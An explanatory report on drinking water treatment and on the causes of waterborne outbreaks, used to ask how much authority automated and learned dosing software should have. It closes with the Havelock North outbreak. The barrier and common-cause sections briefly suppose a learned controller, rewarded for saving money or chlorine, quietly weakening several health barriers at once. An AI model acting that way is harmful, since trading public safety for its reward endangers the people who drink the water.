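# Waterborne outbreaks and treatment failures as lessons for automated water operations

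## How a drinking water plant works and what software controls in it

A drinking water treatment plant takes water from a river, lake, reservoir or well, removes or kills whatever in it could cause illness, and pumps it to people's taps. When treatment fails, a whole town may drink contaminated water before anyone notices, and the illness that follows is a waterborne outbreak. Wealthy countries with modern plants still have such outbreaks, and public inquiries have reconstructed a number of them, some hour by hour. Computers now do much of the routine work in these plants, and a few utilities let software trained on past data decide how much chemical to add. The inquiries provide a good deal of evidence on how much authority such software should have, but using that evidence requires knowing what happens at each stage of treatment and what the computers control there.

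### From source to tap

River and lake water carries clay, decaying plant matter and microbes, and after heavy rain it may also carry manure from fields. Operators monitor its condition mainly by measuring turbidity, or cloudiness. An instrument shines light into the water, measures how much the particles scatter sideways and reports the result in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU).

The finest particles stay suspended in water because most carry a negative charge and repel each other. In coagulation, the plant adds a chemical such as alum or polyaluminium chloride to neutralise the charge, and slow paddles then bring the particles together into clumps called flocs. Too little coagulant leaves the particles charged, while too much can reverse the charge so that they repel each other again. The right dose changes with turbidity, organic matter, pH and temperature, so it is probably the hardest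 dose in the plant to set.

Next the flocs settle in a large basin where the water moves slowly. Some plants instead use fine air bubbles to float the flocs to the surface, where scrapers remove them. The water then passes through filters, usually deep beds of sand and coal. The gaps between the grains are far wider than a microbe, so filters work mainly because particles stick to the grains, which happens only if coagulation has neutralized enough of the particles' charge. The wrong coagulant dose therefore makes filters perform poorly. A rise in turbidity after filtration suggests that particles, possibly pathogens, are getting through.

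Source protection, filtration and disinfection are barriers, measures that stop or remove contamination. Engineers rate a barrier by its log removal, a scale in powers of ten. A 1-log barrier lets through one particle in 10, and a 3-log barrier one in 1,000. The logs of successive barriers add up, so a 3-log filter followed by 2-log disinfection lets through one organism in 100,000, provided that no single fault disables both.

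Disinfection usually means adding chlorine. Some of the chlorine reacts with organic matter, iron, ammonia and microbes, and this amount is called the chlorine demand. The chlorine left over is the residual. If the plant adds 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L) and the water uses up 1.4, the residual is 0.6 mg/L. If manure reaches the source and pushes the demand above 2.0 mg/L, the same dose leaves no residual. A residual that falls towards zero is therefore a sign that disinfection may have failed.

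The last chemical step is corrosion control. Acidic or mineral-poor water dissolves lead, copper and iron from pipes, so plants raise the pH or add orthophosphate, which forms a thin mineral layer on the pipe wall. The water then sits in storage tanks and flows through the mains, where its chlorine keeps decaying and a drop in pressure can let dirty water in through cracks.

To check the water people receive, utilities have a laboratory test samples for indicator bacteria, above all *E. coli*, whose presence signals faecal contamination. *Monitoring and Measurement*, a chapter in the second report of Ontario's public inquiry into the Walkerton outbreak, explains the weakness of this test. Chlorine kills *E. coli* easily, so finding it shows that disinfection was inadequate, but water without it may still contain parasites such as *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium*, which may survive a dose that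 kills *E. coli*.

| Stage | What the plant adds | What staff or instruments measure | When an effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coagulation | Coagulant; often acid or alkali | Flow, turbidity, pH, temperature, particle charge | Charge within minutes; turbidity only after settling |
| Settling or flotation | Usually nothing | Turbidity of the clarified water | Several hours for settling, under an hour for flotation |
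| Filtration | Sometimes a polymer | Turbidity after each filter, pressure loss across the bed | Minutes to an hour |
| Disinfection | Chlorine, ozone or ultraviolet light | Chlorine residual, flow, pH, temperature | Minutes to hours |
| Corrosion control | Alkali, orthophosphate | pH in the plant; metals at the tap | pH within minutes; metals after weeks or months |
| Storage and pipes | Sometimes more chlorine | Residual, pressure, tank level, *E. coli* samples | Hours to days; a day or so for the laboratory |

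Delays in measuring water quality limit what automatic control can do. The Walkerton Inquiry distinguished real-time measurements, such as turbidity, disinfectant residual, pressure and flow, from laboratory results, which arrive after people have drunk the water. Because no instrument could measure microbes in real time, the Inquiry concluded that operators must rely on the treatment process itself and can use microbial tests only to check it afterwards.

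### How much chlorine, for how long

Chlorine disinfection depends on both concentration and contact time, so regulators use CT, the residual concentration C in mg/L multiplied by the contact time T in minutes. According to North Carolina's environment department (DEQ), the CT values in the US rule for surface water achieve at least 3-log inactivation of *Giardia* and 4-log inactivation of viruses (inactivated organisms can no longer infect anyone).

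Tables give the CT that each target requires. The Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* require a CT of 210 mg·min/L for 3-log inactivation of *Giardia* in water at 0.5 °C and pH 7.0 with a residual of 1.0 mg/L, which means three and a half hours of contact. At pH 8.0 the requirement rises to 304. Viruses require a much lower CT. The Iowa Administrative Code's *CT Tables for Virus Inactivation Under the Groundwater Rule* require 11.6 mg·min/L for 4-log inactivation at 1 °C, 8.7 for 3-log and 5.8 for 2-log, so each further tenfold reduction requires another 2.9.

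A plant that filters its water does not need to get the full CT of 210 from chlorine. SaskOER's *Disinfection Calculations*, a training text for operators, notes that US regulators give log credits for filtration. Conventional treatment normally earns 2.5 logs against *Giardia*, which leaves half a log for chlorine, or a CT of about 35. Suppose 500 cubic metres of water an hour flows through a 1,000 cubic metre tank. In theory the water stays for 120 minutes, but some of it reaches the outlet sooner, so an engineer might count only 60. At a chlorine residual of 1.0 mg/L the CT is then 60, which is well above 35 but far below 210. If the filters fail, the plant loses the credit and the same chlorine dose is no longer enough. Software that reduces chlorine to save money therefore needs the state of the filters as an input, along with flow, pH and temperature.

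Chlorine is impractical against *Cryptosporidium*. Outside a host, the parasite exists as an oocyst, a dormant cell about five thousandths of a millimetre across, inside a tough layered wall of cross-linked proteins and fats. Chlorine penetrates this wall very slowly. Even in warm water, the CT for 3-log inactivation is on the order of 10,000 mg·min/L, or about a week of contact at 1 mg/L. No plant can hold its water that long, so it has to filter the oocysts out or use ultraviolet light or ozone.

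### Instruments and control loops

Operators traditionally find the coagulant dose with a jar test. They fill a row of beakers with raw water, add a different dose to each, stir them fast and then slowly, let the flocs settle and measure the turbidity of the water above them. The lowest dose that gives clear water becomes the plant's dose. The method is reliable, but the result applies only to the water that was sampled. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a slide presentation by an employee of South Korea's state water company, puts the response time of laboratory-based dosing at over 30 minutes, and a river in flood can change considerably in that time.

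A streaming current monitor is faster than a jar test. It samples the water just after coagulant is added, and a small piston pushes the sample back and forth past surfaces that particles stick to. The moving water carries loose ions with it, and electrodes measure the resulting current, which depends on the charge left on the particles. Operators note the reading that matches a good jar test result and try to hold it. The reading shifts with pH and dissolved salts, so they have to check it against new jar tests from time to time.

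Once someone has chosen a dose, the simplest automation is flow-proportional dosing, in which the pump speeds up and slows down with the flow of water. At a dose of 30 mg/L, the pump delivers 30 kilograms of chemical an hour when the flow is 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and 36 kilograms when it is 1,200. This keeps the concentration constant even when the water's quality changes and it needs a different dose.

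In feedback control, the operator enters a setpoint, such as a chlorine residual of 0.8 mg/L, and the controller compares it with the measured value and raises or lowers the dose to close the gap. The control is only as accurate as the measurement. If the sample line to the chlorine analyser blocks and the reading falls to zero, the controller keeps adding more chlorine because the reading stays at zero. Delay is also a problem. If a controller corrects the coagulant dose every five minutes but the turbidity reading takes three hours to respond, it will have made 36 corrections before the first one shows in the reading.

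In most plants, small industrial computers run these loops. Above them, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects and displays readings, raises alarms and sends commands to pumps and valves. Interlocks should work independently of both. An interlock is a fixed rule or device that stops equipment under a stated condition, such as cutting the chlorine pump when the water stops flowing, whatever the controller or operator has commanded. The Walkerton Inquiry recommended that every municipal plant in Ontario continuously measure turbidity, residual and pressure, with alarms and, where needed, automatic shut-off. It favoured automation, which frees operators from repetitive work that dulls attention, but did not regard it as a substitute for trained staff.

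### Three grades of authority

None of the controls above needs a learned system, meaning software whose predictions or actions come from a model fitted to data instead of handwritten rules. When a utility adds one, the important question is what the software is allowed to do with its output.

In prediction mode, the software only forecasts a quantity, such as the turbidity of the settled water three hours from now, and people decide how to use the forecast. In advisory mode, it recommends an action, such as raising the coagulant dose to 34 mg/L, and an operator decides whether to take it. In closed-loop control, it changes the dose itself. A wrong forecast does little harm if nobody acts on it. An operator can reject a wrong recommendation, but a tired operator who has accepted the last two hundred may not check the next one carefully. In closed-loop control, only the limits and interlocks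 can stop an error from affecting the water.

The grades can blur into each other. *Agentic AI In The Water Sector* (Dhanasekar and Moskovitz, 2026), a trade-press column, recommends starting with human sign-off and moving later to "bounded autonomy", in which the software might adjust chemical dosing by up to 10% without asking. This is closed-loop control within a limit, and the limit's effect depends on what the 10% is measured against. Measuring it against a fixed reference dose caps the total change. If it is measured against the current dose, eight permitted increases in a row would more than double the dose, which would take 40 minutes at one increase every five minutes.

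According to Huang, Chen and colleagues in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model for water treatment*, most machine-learning models for coagulant dosing learn from operators' judgements, which vary from one operator to the next. Such a model can predict operators' choices very accurately and still give a poor dose.

### What runs in real plants in 2026

Prediction has the longest record, which includes research such as the study at Drayton Valley in Alberta and commercial tools that forecast pump failures. K-water, Shin's employer, has the most ambitious deployment. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes how sensors feed the SCADA system, a model trained on three years of data calculates control values, and the software then operates the equipment. The same plants also have systems with lower grades of automation. A maintenance system diagnoses pump faults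 from vibration, and an energy system suggests operating plans.

In the system described in Shin's slides, the software reads raw-water temperature, pH, turbidity and conductivity, assigns the water to one of ten classes, predicts a coagulant dose with a regression model and applies it. It recalculates every one to five minutes across eight treatment stages. Water unlike anything in the records will still be assigned to one of the ten classes unless the software also tests for unfamiliar water, and the slides do not mention such a test. The inputs to the filter schedule include the time-of-day electricity price, so cost affects how the plant runs its filters, which are a health barrier.

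Sources disagree on how autonomous these plants are. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a page from an international certification scheme for infrastructure, claims that the first of them "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government says that people have minimal involvement in chemical dosing there, but also that the plant has 25 employees working in shifts. According to 아시아투데이's *[통합물관리, 미래를 연다②] 사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다*, a May 2026 article in the South Korean daily Asia Today, K-water had converted 43 plants by the end of 2025, all at the first of three levels of autonomy, and hopes to introduce the second by 2030. The same newspaper's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진*, on inspection robots, describes the AI functions as currently an aid to staff. Together, these sources support only the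 conclusion that the plants use closed-loop dosing with people on duty.

The benefits are harder to establish. K-water reports that chemical costs fell by more than 4%, while the Blue Dot Network reports a 14% cut in chemical use at Hwaseong. Cost and quantity need not fall by the same percentage, but neither source states a baseline, which matters because a dry year needs less coagulant than a wet one. Asia Today puts the savings across the 43 plants at 11 billion won in 2025, compared with 48.1 billion won spent on building the system. All these figures come from K-water or its certifier, and none shows whether the filtered water stayed clear during a storm.

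South Korea's experience with "smart" wastewater treatment is a reason for caution. The newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that the government had spent more than 60 billion won on pilot plants without setting performance criteria, and that 5 of the 17 used more electricity or chemicals during the project (김 (2026), *[단독] 600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다…5곳은 전기·약품 더 써*).

K-water is nevertheless selling its system abroad. The Korea Herald reported a contract for a plant in Ho Chi Minh City that includes automated chemical dosing (*K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam*), and 주 (2026) reported a second, for Hanoi, in late October (*수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입*). In Korea, the city of Daejeon announced that automatic coagulant dosing at its Wolpyeong plant would be in full operation from May 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation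 of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*). A national research institute announced a demonstration of autonomous treatment control in December 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*).

In North America, the company RLCore launched RLTune at the 2026 conference of the American Water Works Association. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour according to how well its earlier actions scored. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLTune runs on top of a plant's existing controls, starts from a year or two of historical data and can then change chemical doses, pump settings and blower speeds by itself. Operators can take over at any time because, as chief executive Ganesh Rao explained, they know about events such as a football game that the software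 has no information about. He expected one customer to save 15% to 20% on its power bill, but that figure came from a simulation, and the customer had only just signed.

Some learned controllers have been tested only in simulation. Monsia, Young and colleagues trained theirs to add chlorine at five points in a simulated pipe network, reasoning that nobody can experiment on a live one (*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, 2026). Monsia, Francon and colleagues had earlier entered a preliminary version in a competition, and it had shown little sign of learning (*Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems*, 2025).

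Utilities already let software set doses, on evidence that comes mostly from its developers. Anyone putting such software in charge of a plant, or judging whether someone else may, needs to work through these steps in order: list what goes wrong, provide barriers against it, choose the measurements, set the doses and the limits around them, decide what alarms do and when to warn the public, staff the plant, and test the system in stages before giving it more authority. Investigators have documented past mistakes at each step.

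## The causes that recur in outbreaks in wealthy countries

An inquiry into one outbreak shows how a single plant failed, but a designer needs to compare many outbreaks to list everything a plant must withstand. Several researchers have compiled collections of outbreaks, each with different rules for which outbreaks to include and how to count their causes.

### What researchers counted

The longest record comes from the United States, where health departments voluntarily report outbreaks to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Craun (2012) analysed 733 outbreaks in public water systems between 1971 and 2008, with 579,582 reported illnesses and 116 deaths. Investigators named a single deficiency in nearly all of them. Untreated or inadequately treated groundwater accounted for 49% of the deficiencies, and surface water with the same problem for 20%. Another 16% were in building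 plumbing and 10% in mains and storage tanks.

The CDC's figures for 2015 to 2020 differ greatly from the other collections, which mainly cover gut infections. Kunz, Lawinger and colleagues (2024), in *Surveillance of Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water*, counted 214 outbreaks, 184 of them from *Legionella*, a bacterium that grows in warm plumbing and causes pneumonia when people breathe in droplets. Most of the factors that investigators reported for these outbreaks were inside the building, where a treatment plant has little control. Only 24 outbreaks caused gut infections, with 61 contributing factors among them. Of these factors, 34 concerned the water source and 19 the treatment. The most common single factor was a complete lack of disinfection.

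Risebro, Doria and colleagues (2007) studied 61 outbreaks of gut infection from public supplies in Europe in *Fault tree analysis of the causes of waterborne outbreaks*. A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and branches backwards into the events that could have led to it. The team scored each event by its percentage contribution to the outbreak. In *Safe drinking water and waterborne outbreaks*, Moreira and Bondelind (2017) searched published articles from 15 countries and attributed 11 outbreaks to problems in groundwater, 13 to surface water, 18 to treatment and 26 to the distribution network. They appear to have counted one outbreak twice, because a 2004 Ohio outbreak of 1,450 cases is listed under both groundwater and distribution.

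Steve and Elizabeth Hrudey, of the University of Alberta, compiled case histories from 15 affluent countries over about 30 years in their 2004 book, *Safe Drinking Water*. *A role for human reliability analysis (HRA) in preventing drinking water incidents* (Wu, Hrudey and colleagues, 2009) coded 61 of the book's cases by type of failure. (The paper sometimes gives 62, because the case numbering skips 33.) In a later paper, the Hrudeys grouped 24 outbreaks since Walkerton by theme.

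| Collection | Outbreaks | How the researchers counted causes | Causes per outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craun | 733, US public systems, 1971–2008 | Nearly always one deficiency each | 1.0 |
| Moreira and Bondelind | 68, 15 countries, 2000–2014 | One group each | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 61, affluent countries, 1974–2001 | Every failure in the case history | 2.9 |
| Kunz and colleagues | 214, United States, 2015–2020 | Factors selected on a reporting form | 3.2, where anyone reported a factor |
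| Risebro and colleagues | 61, European Union | Every event in the fault tree | 3.25 |

The European outbreaks average about three times as many recorded causes as the American outbreaks before 2008, mainly because the studies counted causes differently. A designer can therefore use these studies to rank causes within one collection but should not add the collections together. Adding them would also count some outbreaks twice, since Milwaukee is in both Craun's data and Wu's, and Walkerton is in both Wu's data and Moreira and Bondelind's.

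### Seven recurring causes

Extreme weather and changes in the source water are recurring causes of outbreaks. Wu and colleagues list extreme weather as a physical cause in 12 of their 61 outbreaks. In four more, staff did not recognize the danger from a flood, a drought or other severe weather. Heavy rain was a factor in 6 of Moreira and Bondelind's 11 groundwater outbreaks, usually because it washed manure or sewage into a well. *Drinking-water safety* (2008), a review of documented outbreaks, describes the general pattern as a significant change in conditions that suddenly challenges the system. Other such changes include a chemical spill and toxins from algae, both in the CDC's report for 2013 and 2014, *Surveillance for Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water*.

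**A missing barrier.** In 205 of Craun's outbreaks the water was untreated, and 189 of those outbreaks were in systems that used groundwater. His figures for surface water are the best evidence in any of the collections, because he divided the number of outbreaks by the number of systems. From 1981 to 1990, untreated surface water systems had 19.0 infectious outbreaks per 10,000 systems per year, those with disinfection alone had 16.1, and those with both filtration and disinfection had 3.2. Disinfection alone therefore helped little, which makes sense because *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium* withstand chlorine well.

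Craun's groundwater figures show how such rates can mislead. Between 2001 and 2008, systems that treated their groundwater had about twice the outbreak rate of those that did not (0.40 against 0.21). Disinfection does not cause outbreaks, but utilities probably install it where they already suspect the well is contaminated.

**Equipment failure.** Interrupted disinfection accounts for about 105 of Craun's outbreaks, 85 of them in groundwater systems where chlorine or another disinfectant was the only barrier. Moreira and Bondelind found disinfection problems in 11 of their 18 treatment failures, including a chlorinator that froze and an ultraviolet unit that was out of service. Equipment can also add too much of a chemical. Craun attributes 12 outbreaks to excess fluoride and 7 to excess sodium hydroxide, which plants use to raise pH.

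**Change or maintenance work.** Five of Moreira and Bondelind's 26 distribution outbreaks followed repairs, maintenance or road construction. In one, workers had joined the drinking water system to a supply of partly treated water and left the connection in place. Such a link is called a cross-connection. Cross-connections and backflow, in which water runs the wrong way through a pipe, make up 55% of the distribution deficiencies in Craun's data.

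**Missed or disbelieved signals.** Wu and colleagues counted 11 failures to recognise a warning, 19 failures to respond adequately to one, and 16 cases of mistaken belief that the system was safe. That belief may explain some of the failures. The warnings included turbidity readings, alarms and customer complaints that the water looked or smelled wrong.

**Poor training.** Only two of the 61 case accounts explicitly list licensing or training as a cause, but many describe staff who did not understand their own system. In training slides for operators, Hrudey says they should know what a monitoring signal does and does not mean, what each response can achieve, and when to call for help.

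**Organisational neglect** covers decisions that managers, owners and regulators made, or avoided, long before the outbreak. Before two of the English outbreaks in Wu's table, the utility had not acted on recommendations. *Common themes contributing to recent drinking water disease outbreaks in affluent nations* (Hrudey and Hrudey, 2019) lists complacency, ignorance, failure to learn from experience and "chemophobia". Chemophobia here means opposition to chlorine because of the by-products it forms, although microbes caused the recent fatal outbreaks, as Hrudey points out in Scientia's *Understanding and improving the provision of safe drinking water*. Rewarding an automated controller for using less chlorine would build the same preference into a plant.

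### What software can reach

A dosing system can change only the chemicals and flows the plant lets it control, and a monitoring system can report only what its instruments measure.

| Cause | What dosing or monitoring software can act on | What lies outside its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weather or source change | Coagulant and chlorine doses; closing the intake | Sewage and manure upstream; water too dirty for the plant to treat |
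| Missing barrier | Almost nothing | Filters or disinfection that nobody installed |
| Equipment failure | Detecting a lost residual, starting a standby pump, stopping the flow | Repairs; faults in the sensors it relies on |
| Change or maintenance work | Checking turbidity and residual as the plant restarts | Most work on pipes; cross-connections |
| Missed signals | Raising alarms and repeating them; automatic shutdown | Customer complaints and illness reports, unless someone enters them; whether managers believe an alarm |
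| Poor training | Displaying instructions | Judgement when the instructions do not fit |
| Organisational neglect | Keeping a record of faults | Budgets, ignored recommendations, weak inspection |

Craun's data suggest that automated control of treatment could have addressed at most roughly 43% of the deficiencies. In these 308 of 720 cases, treatment was inadequate or interrupted, so there was usually equipment for software to control. In 28% there was no treatment, and most of the remaining 29% arose in pipes and plumbing. The true share must be lower than 43%, because "inadequate" disinfection includes both low doses, which a controller could raise, and plants whose design could never have coped. Inadequate or interrupted treatment fell to 19% of deficiencies in 2001 to 2008, partly because *Legionella* had by then become so prominent in the record.

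### How causes combine

Wu and colleagues give two or more causes for 54 of their 61 outbreaks, and in 50 the causes come from different classes, such as a storm and a design fault. Risebro and colleagues found the same pattern in Europe, where 34 of their outbreaks had faults in both the source and treatment. Distribution faults appeared in 19 outbreaks and often acted alone, averaging 87% of the total contribution. This is expected, because water in the mains has already passed the plant's barriers and only its chlorine residual protects it.

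An outbreak listed under one cause can have had several. Moreira and Bondelind put Walkerton under contaminated groundwater, but Wu and colleagues list seven causes for it, including poor source protection, untrained operators and too little chlorine. Moreira and Bondelind also note that the outbreaks they attribute to surface water must have involved a failure at the plant, which should have treated the contaminated water.

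The causes are often linked, which matters for anyone estimating the risk that they will combine. Suppose heavy rain contaminates a river on one day in 100, and a plant gets its coagulant dose badly wrong on one day in 100. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But rain also makes the right dose harder to find. If the dose is wrong on half of the rainy days, they coincide on one day in 200, or nearly twice a year. A learned system trained mostly on data from dry weather has the same problem, since its predictions are likely to be worst when the river is most dangerous.

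### Human error

Wu and colleagues based their coding on the work of the psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Active errors, such as ignoring an alarm, take effect quickly, and front-line staff usually make them. Latent errors, such as poor design or skipped maintenance, may lie unnoticed for years. Wu and colleagues counted 66 active errors, 64 latent errors, 39 physical or environmental causes and 6 failures by consumers, regulators or other outsiders. (These add up to 175, though their printed total is 172.)

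The near-equal split between active and latent errors is uncertain because the coding was inconsistent. A lack of disinfection was usually coded as latent, but as active for one Finnish outbreak. Inadequate training was defined as a latent error, yet Walkerton's untrained operators were coded as an active one. It is safer to conclude that both types are common than that either predominates.

Wu and colleagues also divided an incident into phases: contamination, detection of an abnormality, warning, recognition of the warning, and finally investigation and recovery. Contaminated water may flow for days or weeks, which leaves more time to intervene than an aircraft crash does. Instruments can shorten the time to a warning, but they do little to help people accept that the warning is real. In nine of the outbreaks that Wu and colleagues cite for the recognition phase, staff did not respond to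 warnings at all.

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of such failures. One method, HEART, starts with a basic error rate for a task and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely. The multiplier is (E − 1) × A + 1, where E is the condition's full effect and A is the proportion of that effect that applies. In Wu and colleagues' example, the basic rate is 0.002, or one error in 500 attempts. Inexperience has a full effect of 2 and applies at half strength, so its multiplier is 1.5. The other multipliers are 3.4 for having to do the opposite of a learned habit, 2.2 for misjudging the risk, 1.25 for conflicting objectives and 1.4 for low morale. Together, the five multipliers raise the error rate to about 0.04, or one in 25.

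This is only an illustration, and Wu and colleagues called for research on how to collect error data in water utilities. Still, it suggests a drawback of automation. An operator who takes over from a controller after watching it for a year may be out of practice and may also have to reverse what it was doing, so at least two of the multipliers would apply.

### What the collections leave out

Most small outbreaks probably go unnoticed. Pouey, Galey and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of a national waterborne disease outbreak surveillance system*, searched French health insurance data for 2010 to 2019 and found 3,323 clusters of gastroenteritis that deserved investigation as possibly waterborne. Many may have had another cause, but Moreira and Bondelind's tables list only four French outbreaks for 2000 to 2014. The tables also list 15 Nordic outbreaks, whereas researchers who asked the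 Nordic authorities and utilities directly found 175 for a similar period. For Sweden, Finland and Denmark, the two sources give numbers of people who fell ill that are of the same order, which suggests that the missing outbreaks were mostly small.

Large outbreaks therefore dominate the evidence, especially counts of illnesses. Milwaukee alone accounts for 403,000 of the 579,582 illnesses in Craun's data, or 70%, and that estimate is uncertain. A reader's comment on Haycock's *How the outbreak of disease changed the way we engineer water* (2025) quotes the Hrudeys' 2014 book, *Ensuring Safe Drinking Water*, which found "valid reasons to question the magnitude" of the number. The quotation is second-hand, but relying on one estimate would be a problem even if it were right. The data on causes are also incomplete, since Kunz and colleagues had no contributing factors for 70 of their 214 outbreaks.

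Outbreak collections include almost no near misses. Wu and colleagues suggest that there may often have been unreported cases in which customers complained, the utility responded and nobody fell ill. Those cases would show which defences work. The collections also cannot show how many other plants had the same faults without making anyone ill. Craun's outbreak rates are the main exception, but they compare types of treatment, not training or management.

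Hindsight is also hard to correct for, because Wu and colleagues knew how each case ended when they coded it. They could call a utility's belief that its well was safe mistaken because an outbreak had followed, but other utilities may have believed the same about similar wells for decades without harm. The 11 unrecognised warnings have the same weakness, because nobody counted the similar turbidity spikes and complaints that were not followed by an outbreak. An engineer who sets alarms to catch the signals in these case histories therefore also needs the plant's records from ordinary days to find out how often those alarms would have gone off when nothing was wrong.

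## Providing more than one barrier: water safety plans and the Havelock North outbreak

Storms, breakdowns and mistakes will keep happening, so a plant has to supply safe water even when one of its barriers fails. Under the multiple-barrier approach, a utility puts several barriers between the contamination and the tap and assumes that any of them may fail on any day. The utility records them in a water safety plan, which lists the hazards from source to tap, the control for each, the limits on that control and what to do when a reading passes a limit. The New Zealand town of Havelock North had such a plan in August 2016, but its only barrier was the ground above its wells, and thousands of its 14,000 residents fell ill.

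### Writing the plan

Water safety planning comes from the food industry, and the World Health Organization recommends it to water suppliers everywhere. It starts with a map of the system, which staff have to check against the actual pipes. In August 2017, staff in Dunedin, New Zealand, emptied a reservoir of untreated water into pipes that their records wrongly showed as separate from the drinking water network. According to the second report of the Havelock North Drinking Water Inquiry, staff found out when residents complained about murky water.

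The team then lists what could go wrong at each point and ranks the hazards. A common method scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two, so a likely hazard (4) with major consequences (4) scores 16. For each serious hazard the team chooses a control and a critical limit, the reading at which staff must assume that the control no longer works. Staff must be able to get that reading in time to act, which rules out *E. coli* counts because the results take too long. The team also decides in advance what the corrective action is and who takes it. Finally, someone checks that the whole arrangement works, using evidence other than the daily readings.

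The table shows what the entries might look like for a town that uses well water. The limits are only illustrative.

| Hazard | Control | Critical limit | Corrective action | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runoff enters the well after a storm | Sealed bore head, no livestock nearby | Water in the bore chamber, or turbidity above 1 NTU | Stop the pump and switch to another source | Open the chamber; test the seals and the cut-off |
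| Bacteria and viruses in the well water | Chlorine | Residual below 0.5 mg/L after the contact tank | Stop the flow to the town | *E. coli* samples; hand-held chlorine test |
| *Cryptosporidium* in the well water | Ultraviolet light | Light intensity too low for the required dose | Close the outlet valve | Compare the sensor with a reference sensor |
| Dirty water enters the mains | Steady pressure, backflow valves, chlorine residual | Loss of pressure at any gauge | Isolate and flush the pipe; consider a boil water notice | Samples from taps across the town |

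Software can monitor the limits and carry out most of these actions faster than a person can, but it cannot add a hazard that is missing from the water safety plan.

### When two barriers amount to one

Log removals add up only while the barriers are working, and how often the barriers fail together matters more than how well they perform when working. Suppose a plant treats its water with ultraviolet light and then with chlorine. Each gives 3-log inactivation of bacteria and is out of action 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. When both are working, one bacterium in a million survives.

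If the failures are independent, both barriers are out together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. The average share of bacteria that survive is then:

(0.9801 × 0.000001) + (0.0198 × 0.001) + (0.0001 × 1) ≈ 0.00012

The three terms cover the time when both barriers work, when only one works and when neither works. Overall, about 1 in 8,300 bacteria get through, a 3.9-log reduction, well short of the nominal 6-log. About 83% of the bacteria that reach the town in a year do so in the 53 minutes when neither barrier works.

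Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as the loss of a shared power supply. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. Each barrier is still out for 88 hours a year, so its maintenance record looks the same as before.

| Arrangement | Time with no working barrier, per year | Average share that survives | Average log inactivation |
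|---|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 88 hours | 1 in 91 | 2.0 |
| Two barriers, independent failures | 53 minutes | 1 in 8,300 | 3.9 |
| Two barriers, a tenth of failures shared | 9.5 hours | 1 in 910 | 3.0 |
| Two barriers, all failures shared | 88 hours | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |

When the barriers share one failure in ten, about nine times as many bacteria get through as when they share none. Adding a third or fourth barrier on the same power supply would hardly help, because the shared cause would still disable every barrier 0.1% of the time, letting through at least 1 bacterium in 1,000 on average. Removing the shared cause, or arranging for it to stop the flow of water as well, would help far more. If a power cut stops the pumps supplying the town along with the lamps and the chlorine pump, people run short of water but do not receive untreated water.

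The number of barriers also depends on the organism. Chlorine does almost nothing to *Cryptosporidium*, so the same plant has only one barrier against that parasite, regardless of its power supply.

### One program for every barrier

A controller can also be a shared cause of failure. Suppose one program sets both the chlorine dose and the UV lamp power from a single flow meter, and a fault makes the meter read 500 cubic metres an hour when the true flow is 1,000. The program halves the chlorine feed, so the dose is 1.0 mg/L instead of the intended 2.0 mg/L. If the chlorine demand is 1.4 mg/L, no residual remains. The program also dims the lamps to suit the lower flow. Its estimate of the contact time doubles, because slower water would spend longer in the tank, so the display shows better disinfection than before even though both barriers are weaker.

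Running a second copy of the program as a backup would not catch this error, because the copy would make the same mistake from the same reading. Learned systems can also have other faults that affect several barriers together. A gap in the training data can affect every dose the model sets, and a faulty update can reach all the barriers within hours. If the developers reward the model for saving money, it may cut back on several barriers at once, each by an amount that would be safe if the others were at full strength.

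K-water's software recalculates settings for eight treatment stages in a working plant, so one bad decision by the program can affect every stage. The plant can still have more than one barrier if each stage has its own sensor and an interlock that the software cannot change, because the first interlock that works can stop the error. To count barriers, a designer can ask, for each one, what would still stop the water if the program, its sensors and its power supply all failed together. It also helps to update the software for one barrier at a time and to have a person check the results with a separate instrument.

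### How the water in Havelock North became contaminated

Hastings District Council supplied Havelock North with untreated water from an aquifer under the edge of the town, mostly through two wells, or bores, on Brookvale Road. National standards allowed this for a "secure" source, which had to meet three criteria. One was that surface conditions did not affect the water, which a supplier could show with tests indicating that none of it was less than a year old. Another was that an expert judged the bore head, the top of the bore, to be properly sealed. The council believed that impermeable layers confined the aquifer. Its plan also recorded "a strong resistance to chlorination" among residents.

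The *Report of the Havelock North Drinking Water Inquiry* (Government Inquiry into Havelock North Drinking Water, 2017) gives the most detailed account of the outbreak. Heavy rain on 5 and 6 August 2016 washed sheep droppings from paddocks into a pond about 90 metres from bore 1. The pond water sank into the aquifer, which had only a thin and variable protective layer, and the pump drew the water into the bore.

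Four experts, two from each side of a dispute between the local councils, jointly judged this route to be 78% likely. They gave a 20% probability that floodwater filled the underground chamber around the bore head and ran in through loose cable seals, and 2% that water leaked down the outside of the bore. The evidence that sheep were the source is stronger, because the same genetic types of *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, turned up in the paddocks, the bore chambers and the patients.

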